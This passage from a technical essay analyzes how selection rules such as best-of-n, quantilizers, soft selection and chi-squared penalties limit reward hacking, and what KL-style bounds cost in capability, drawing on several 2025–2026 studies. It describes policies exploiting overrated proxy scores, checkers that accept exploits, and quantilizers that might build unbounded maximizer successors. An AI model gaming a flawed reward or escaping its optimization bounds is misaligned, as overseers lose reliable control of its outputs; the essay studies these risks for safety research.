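| Hacks picked, if they fill the top 1% of ranks | 9.6% | 10% |
| Hacks picked, if they are spread evenly over the top tenth | 6.5% | 10% |
| Hacks picked, if they are spread evenly over the second tenth | 2.4% | 0% |

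The quantilizer gets more proxy reward under the same cap. Best-of-10 looks much safer by KL divergence but gives almost no extra protection against the highest-scoring hacks.

The KL figure for best-of-10 comes from the usual formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula gives an upper limit, not the exact value as earlier papers had claimed. For example, if the base policy flips a fair coin and heads scores higher, best-of-n almost always returns heads when n is large. Its true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the base policy is unlikely to give the same answer twice in n tries, as with most long answers.

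### When more samples must eventually hurt

Khalaf and colleagues, who proved that the true-reward curve turns at most once, also show when it must rise and then fall as n grows. This happens if, when the base policy's answers are ranked by proxy reward, true reward rises with rank at the bottom of the ranking but falls with rank at the very top. The middle of the ranking then affects only where the peak lies. With larger n, best-of-n picks from a thinner slice at the top, so the trend there eventually determines whether true reward rises or falls.

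Suppose an answer's true reward equals its proxy rank for the bottom 95% of answers, then falls steadily from 0.95 to 0 over the top 5%. Average true reward is 0.48 under the base policy and peaks at 0.72 with best-of-6. Drawing more samples lowers it, to 0.69 with best-of-10 and 0.34 with best-of-50, which is reward hacking in the strict sense. This happens even though the proxy is exactly right about 95% of answers.

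### Choosing by weighted chance

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to

$$e^{s \cdot \text{proxy reward}}.$$

The sharpness s controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. At s = 0, every sample is equally likely to be chosen, which is equivalent to sampling from the base policy. As s grows, the rule approaches plain best-of-n.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, proves that for a fixed sharpness s, the result approaches the exact solution of a KL-penalized objective with β = 1/s as the number of samples n grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but sharper selection needs far more samples. If scores run from 0 to 1, 1,000 samples guarantee a gap of less than 0.04 nats at s = 5, while the same guarantee at s = 10 takes about 150,000.

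Softening also limits the risk, however many samples the system draws. With scores from 0 to 1, no answer can become more than e^s times as likely. If the scores are spread evenly, the limit is much lower, about 10 at s = 10. Under plain best-of-n, every extra sample raises the limit.

The drawback is having to choose both n and s. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting. It draws one sample plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If the proxy ranks are spread evenly, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average rank. With ten samples on average, that rank is 0.90 and the divergence is 1.32 nats. Best-of-Poisson imitates a KL penalty without training, but optimizing the proxy too hard can still lower the true reward, as it can with best-of-n.

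### Finding the right strength

To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues use an algorithm called HedgeTune:

1. Collect a set of answers and score each with both the proxy reward and the true reward.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank among the answers.
3. For a given strength, calculate how often the rule would pick each rank, and from that how fast the true reward changes as the strength increases.
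4. Search for the strength at which the rate of change is zero.

For soft selection, the last condition means that sharper selection helps as long as, among the answers the rule currently picks, higher-ranked ones still tend to be better. The curve peaks where that correlation disappears. It has at most one turning point, so the search can't settle on a lower peak.

HedgeTune needs true rewards only once, to calibrate the rule. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or from a reward model that needs too much compute to run on every answer. Any flaw in that substitute carries over to the selection strength that HedgeTune sets.

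In their first test, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt with a small Pythia model and made the proxy wrong only about the highest-scoring ones. When it was wrong about the top 5%, soft selection with the best sharpness earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onward. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxy models on a gold model's preferences, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Tuned soft selection reached the peak reward and stayed there as n grew. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best sharpness was zero, which means no selection. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) similarly found that softening helps when the reward model is weak.

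### Pessimistic selection

The n-times cap also limits the scoring error on the answers best-of-n picks. Suppose the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's answers is ε². Since best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, the mean squared error on the answers it picks is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. With scores from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, the average error can reach 0.1 for n = 4 and 0.5 for n = 100. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that on some tasks the loss grows at about this rate.

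Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, imitates a χ² penalty instead of a KL penalty. It multiplies each answer's base probability by

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\text{proxy reward} - t}{\beta}\right\},$$

where β is the strength of the penalty and t is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers below the threshold drop out, and above it the weight grows in a straight line, not exponentially. The algorithm estimates t from n samples, then goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. The most that any answer's probability can grow depends on β and not on n. More samples therefore only make the approximation better, and for any β the true reward has a guaranteed minimum that holds however large n gets.

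The next table compares four rules. The middle column shows each rule at a setting where no answer becomes more than ten times as likely. The last column shows each rule at its best setting for the earlier example, in which the top 5% of answers are overrated.

| Selection rule | Average proxy rank with a tenfold cap | Highest true reward in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Soft selection from a very large sample | 0.90 | 0.70 |
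| Best-of-n | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| χ² penalty | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Quantilizer | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Soft selection comes last because exponential weights still favor the very top of the ranking, where all the errors are. The quantilizer does best, at q = 0.22, because it gives the overrated answers no more weight than the good ones just below them. The methods could compare differently if the errors were elsewhere in the ranking, but the example shows that randomizing alone isn't enough to beat a well-chosen n.

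Huang and colleagues tested their method on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with up to 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows the change in accuracy from the base policy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each figure is uncertain by about one point.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
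| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, the penalty prevented reward hacking but left almost no gain over the base policy. With the two strongest, no reward hacking occurred. The comparison also favors the penalty, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but kept n at 8,192, when a developer could have drawn fewer samples.

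Sriraman and Block (2026) make this objection in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, noting that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly beat the χ² method in practice, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed. They also prove that best-of-n is optimal if we measure success by how often an answer beats the base policy's, and the reward model's error by how often it ranks two typical answers in the wrong order. Best-of-n still hacks the reward when n is too large, so they propose a penalty that applies only to the part of an answer's probability that exceeds M times its base probability. The quantilizer with q = 1/M has the highest proxy reward of any policy that avoids this penalty entirely, so their method comes close to reinventing the quantilizer. They prove that their method's performance does not decay as n grows.

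*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule for each prompt, based on how the sampled answers' scores are distributed. When high scores are rare, the method selects almost greedily, because the top answer may be much better than the rest. When many answers score close to the maximum, picking the highest gains little proxy reward and mostly selects for errors in it, so the method moves toward the straight-line weights of the χ² penalty. It did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across a range of models.

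### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

All these rules rely on the reward model's ranking of the answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead corrects the scores and then picks the answer with the highest corrected score. It argues that a χ² penalty is too conservative because it restrains every unusual answer equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it.

The method, called caution, trains a second network on typical answers from the base policy to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network's predictions are worse for answers unlike those it was trained on, so the prediction error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy reward and picks the answer with the highest result.

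The experimenters sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored them with OASST and trained the second network only on GSM8K answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selected by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
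| Proxy reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Proxy reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall in accuracy and raised peak accuracy by 3 points, which none of the softer rules clearly did. The paper says accuracy rises steadily with n, but in these figures it drops by 1.5 points at the largest n.

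Surprisingly, the last row shows that ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the two harder sets. On BigBench-Hard, greedy selection by proxy reward ended with fewer than 2% of answers correct, so the reward model made selection worse there. Caution therefore helped more by replacing the flawed proxy with a different signal, familiarity, than by extracting more from the proxy.

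That signal may partly reflect format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000 answers to the same question. The answer lacked the required final line, which familiar answers usually have, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On a different question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. A policy could presumably get past such a penalty by learning to imitate the familiar format, but best-of-n never trains the policy.

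The penalty's strength needed little tuning. On a scale where 0 is the reward model alone and 1 is familiarity alone, accuracy at n = 512 stayed between 79.8% and 81.0% for settings from 0.6 to 1, and fell to 76.0% at 0.4. A more powerful second network did slightly worse because it could also predict the representations of strange answers, so it didn't flag them.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

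In the robot study mentioned earlier, from November 2026, Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested soft selection in a simulated setting where bad choices have physical consequences. At each decision, a robot controller proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each one and scored it, half for safety and half for progress on the task. The experimenters built one of three errors into the verifier: noise of about 10 centimeters in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly, or an arm that responded too strongly.

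The table covers 60 tasks with ten attempts each. The first percentage in each cell is the share of attempts that completed the task safely, and the second is the share that broke a safety rule. Without selection, these shares were 43.8% and 10.3%.

| Error in the verifier | Highest score of 75 | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7 / 7.8 | 53.0 / 5.2 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8 / 9.5 | 52.2 / 7.2 |
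| Noisy positions | 44.5 / 9.8 | 45.8 / 8.2 |

With the two arm errors, soft selection scored 8 to 9 points higher than the unsteered controller. Greedy selection achieved about half of that gain, and softening added the rest. With noisy positions, neither greedy nor soft selection helped much. The softest setting lost most of the gain, and no single sharpness gave both the best safe completion and the fewest violations under every error.

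The advantage over greedy selection is also statistically weak. The difference of 4.3 points is about one and a half standard errors if the attempts are independent. The table also shows only the best of four sharpness settings. Greedy selection with a perfect simulator completed 49.8% of attempts safely, a lower rate than soft selection achieved with a faulty arm. This may be due to chance, or the score, which covers only the next five steps, may be a flawed proxy for finishing the task, in which case softer selection could help even when the simulation is accurate.

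The experimenters also tried changing the weights on safety and progress, following *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), which calibrates the weights of several combined reward models. After seeing the results, they singled out the hardest human-interaction tasks with the arm too strong. In that group, safe completion under greedy selection fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75 with the original weights, but rose from 80% to 86% with calibrated weights. On 57 tasks not used for calibration, the new weights raised safe completion under soft selection by less than 2 percentage points when the arm was too strong and lowered it by more than 5 when the arm was too weak.

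A stricter safety rule would not solve the problem either. When positions were noisy, the experimenters applied a rule that discards every action the verifier predicts to be unsafe. It still selected an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more unsafe actions that the verifier predicts to be safe, and a filter based only on those predictions cannot remove them.

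## How much capability does staying near the base policy cost?

Limiting how much likelier an action can be than under the base policy restricts good actions as well as bad ones. The limit reduces capability only slightly if the base policy already succeeds fairly often, but a tight limit rules out reliable success if the base policy succeeds once in 10,000 tries.

Most experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes language models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, so a bounded policy may lose little capability by staying near the base model. But on some tasks, training has produced solutions that the base model almost never gives. Current methods move a model much further from the base model than the improvement seems to require.

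### The ceiling on skill

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base policy to take any given action. If the base policy succeeds with probability p, the quantilizer therefore succeeds with probability at most p/q. It reaches this maximum only if the proxy ranks every successful action in the top fraction q.

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and the designers allow a distance of 5 nats. A quantilizer with 1/q = e⁵, or about 148, stays within that distance and succeeds at most 1.5% of the time. A policy limited only by KL divergence can spend all 5 nats on this one success. Its highest possible success rate s solves

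$$s\ln\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p} = 5,$$

which gives about 61.5%.

| Distance allowed | 1/q | Quantilizer's ceiling | KL-limited policy's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 2.7 | 0.03% | 15.5% |
| 5 nats | 148 | 1.5% | 61.5% |
| 8 nats | 2,981 | 30% | 90% |
| 9.2 nats | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The calculation works for any rare event, so a rare exploit has the same ceilings as a skill with the same base probability. Suppose a checker accepts both a skill and an exploit, each with a base probability of 1 in 10,000. Among policies within 5 nats of the base policy, the one that passes most often uses each about 33% of the time, and the quantilizer uses each 1.5% of the time.

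A bound works well when the skill is much more common than the hack. If the base policy shows the skill once in 100 tries and the hack once in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can show the skill almost every time while using the hack at most once in 10,000 tries.

### Does training find answers the base model never gives?

Researchers can estimate p, the base model's chance of solving a problem, by sampling. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Making success certain takes ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence from the base policy, so a problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts needs only about 5.5 nats.

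Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same and greatly reduced the share solved within 128 attempts, so this weak penalty did not preserve the base model's range of solutions.

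*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that high pass@k figures can include luck. Answers in AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To check for luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge.

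A smaller test supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) retested a base model on 29 school mathematics problems that it had got wrong and its trained version had got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

The best-known evidence on the other side is ProRL, a 2025 recipe for unusually long training. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL's developers showed that it extended a model's abilities on puzzles where the base model did poorly. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) later tested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of ProRL's developers took part, so the test was unlikely to be hostile. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

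On one hard graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the base model also solved every instance within 2,048 attempts, as did the ProRL model. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tried. The claim that ProRL finds new solutions therefore holds for only a few kinds of puzzle.

### How training can reach what it never sampled

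Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report the clearest case of new solutions in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on a game of shortening strings of letters by fixed rules, which let them check every step it took. The model could fit solutions to the hard problems within its 256-token limit only by merging some steps.

The starting model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test problems. With 95% confidence, its average success rate on them was below about 1 in 10,000, so a quantilizer with 1/q = 148 would succeed at most about 1.4% of the time. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that combined several steps into one.

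The researchers repeated the test on Qwen3-4B with problems about simplifying logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved the long problems even in 1,024 attempts, but the trained model solved 57 of 160 in 16 attempts. In both tests, the starting model could already do the individual steps, and the length limit made complete solutions rare.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a general explanation: training improves the parts of a task separately, and the parts then combine. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 40% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 10,000 tries. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model completes the whole task 35% of the time, even if it never did so in training.

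For agents that use tools over many turns, the evidence conflicts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pretrained models with their released, fully trained versions on three sets of agent tasks. The pretrained models ran with a simple prompt and a lenient parser for their tool calls. The fully trained models did far better with one attempt per task, but the pretrained models usually did better with 128. On WebShop, a simulated online store, pretrained Gemma-4-31B completed more than 85% of tasks within 128 attempts, while the trained version completed 56%.

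*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of move-by-move puzzles, suggests how such losses arise. On hard puzzles, training raised the probability of some correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that their trained agents stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested, the opposite of what Oh and colleagues found. The starting points may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues worked with Qwen3-4B, whose developer had already trained it to follow instructions, so it had less range to lose than a raw pretrained model. But Oh and colleagues also saw a loss of range when they trained agents on a single kind of task, so the starting points can't be the whole explanation.

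### A few nats in principle, hundreds in practice

Training may move a model far from the base policy even when the base model can already solve the problem. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, which raised its single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base and trained models both solved about 61%.

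The researchers then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the base model to start with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of it.

Substituting even 4% of the tokens moves the policy a long way from the base model, by at least 170 nats of KL divergence per answer. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so about 250 tokens in each were substitutes. None of these was the base model's first choice, so the base model gave each a probability of at most one half, and always choosing it adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

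Best-of-256 with an answer key would solve about 61% of the same problems while staying within 4.5 nats of the base policy. That is three times as many as the trained model solves in one attempt, though some of the correct answers would be lucky guesses. It also requires 256 times as many answers and a reliable checker at the time of use, and the checker is usually harder to get.

Much of the 170 nats probably came from changes in style. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording. A KL limit counts changes in wording as well as changes in substance, so a limit tight enough to block rare exploits could also block ordinary training on skills that require little departure from the base policy. This may partly explain why a KL penalty stopped the cheating and most of the learning in the programming experiment with Qwen3-4B.

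Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends toward those closest in KL divergence to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up far from it. They also found that models forget more of their earlier abilities the further they move, so staying close has a benefit even when the reward is correct.

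### Ordinary steps, unusual plans

The ledge and trading examples showed how actions that each look normal can add up to a plan the base policy would almost never follow. Zhu and colleagues measured a similar effect in agents working in a computer terminal. The base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions nearly the same log-probability as its own, with averages of -12.2 and -10.3. Over a whole successful run by the trained agent, however, the trained model's log-probability exceeded the base model's by about 228. For the base model's own successful runs, the difference was 26.

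These figures are rough. The totals for whole runs include the agent's written reasoning, while the figures for single actions do not. The 26 is also too high to be an exact measurement. If the base runs had been sampled from the same policy that scored them, an average of 26 would mean that the trained model succeeded at least e²⁶ (about 200 billion) times as often as the base model. Sampling the base runs at a low temperature, which favors the most likely tokens, could have inflated the figure. Even so, the trained agent's runs were clearly much further from the base policy than its single actions suggest.

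The improvement also seems to come more from better overall planning than from better individual actions. In two tasks where Zhu and colleagues could grade individual actions, the trained model chose the better action in only 47% and 43% of matched situations. When they inserted a mistake just before the action, it chose the better one in 67% and 66%. The trained agents had become good at recovering from errors and carrying on, and their advantage shrank or disappeared when they had few turns.

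In the ten-step task above, making each step 2.25 times as likely to succeed made the whole task about 3,300 times as likely to succeed. A cap loose enough to permit that increase would permit the same increase for a harmful ten-step plan. A cap on the whole plan would prevent the harm, but it would also limit skills that consist of doing many ordinary things in the right order. A strict budget of 20 nats per episode, like the one Cohen and colleagues used, would probably have ruled out most of the successful runs that Zhu and colleagues recorded.

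### A setting that helps until it fails

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that increasing a quantilizer's strength seems to improve performance until "(possibly sudden) failure". An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1% of the base policy's answers are excellent and worth 1 point each, while ordinary answers are worth nothing. One answer in 10,000 is a hack that loses 50 points, but the proxy ranks it first.

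| 1/q | Excellent answers | Hacks | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 1% | 0.01% | 0.005 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 0.49 |
| 200 | 98% | 2% | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | −4.10 |

Every increase in the setting up to 100 helps, because excellent answers and hacks become more common in the same proportion. Beyond 100, no ordinary answers are left to replace, so only hacks become more common. A designer who had seen steady gains from 1 to 100 would have little reason to expect that doubling the setting again would erase those gains.

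Still, doubling 1/q can at most double the rate of any hack. If an audit finds that hacks make up at most 1% of answers, they can make up at most 2% after the next doubling. Designers can therefore raise 1/q in small steps and check for hacks after each one, provided that auditors can recognize a hack and a few hacks do no lasting damage. A KL penalty doesn't limit the increase in this way. In the earlier example with three answers, halving β raised the share of hacks from 10% to 86%.

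Demski and Garrabrant also ask where a trusted distribution comes from, and how to estimate its average error or decide how much risk to accept. In the table, the best setting depends on the hack's base rate and the harm it does, neither of which the designers would know.

### Successors without bounds

An agent that writes software or trains other models may create successors. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too, or to keep its own bound when it modifies itself.

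A quantilizer will seldom build a maximizer if its base policy seldom does. But machine-learning engineers routinely build reward maximizers, so a quantilizer with their behavior as its base policy could do the same. Its designers would have to remove such actions from the base policy or require a person to approve them.

### Raising the ceiling

Since the ceiling is p/q, designers can raise it by improving the base policy instead of loosening the bound. If p rises tenfold and the base rate of hacks stays the same, the quantilizer can succeed ten times as often with no added risk.

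Supervised training on good examples can do this. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts were allowed. Wu and colleagues used one data set to train a 7-billion-parameter model with supervised training and, separately, with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning caused a net loss of solved problems on four of six benchmarks, while supervised training caused no net loss on any of them. The Countdown-Code experiment showed, however, that the examples have to be clean.

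Designers can also proceed in rounds, treating each improved policy as the next base policy. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem if every attempt fails, because there is no success to reinforce. In each of three rounds, they therefore did the following:

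1. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what the model could do.
2. They trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit.
3. They ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

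The caps multiply from round to round, so this keeps the original protection only if someone removes the exploits before the improved policy becomes the new base. ProRL used a KL penalty throughout but periodically reset the reference policy, so the penalty did not keep the final model close to the original one.

The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose would make the base policy safer but not more skilled. They acknowledge that any KL limit strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior could also limit superhuman ability, and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". If people sometimes do a task well, a policy that did it well every time would already be a large improvement. If nobody has ever managed the task, such as curing a currently incurable disease, the base policy's chance of success is close to zero. A policy tied to human behavior could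 then succeed only through a long series of ordinary steps, and a strict KL limit on the whole plan might rule that out too.
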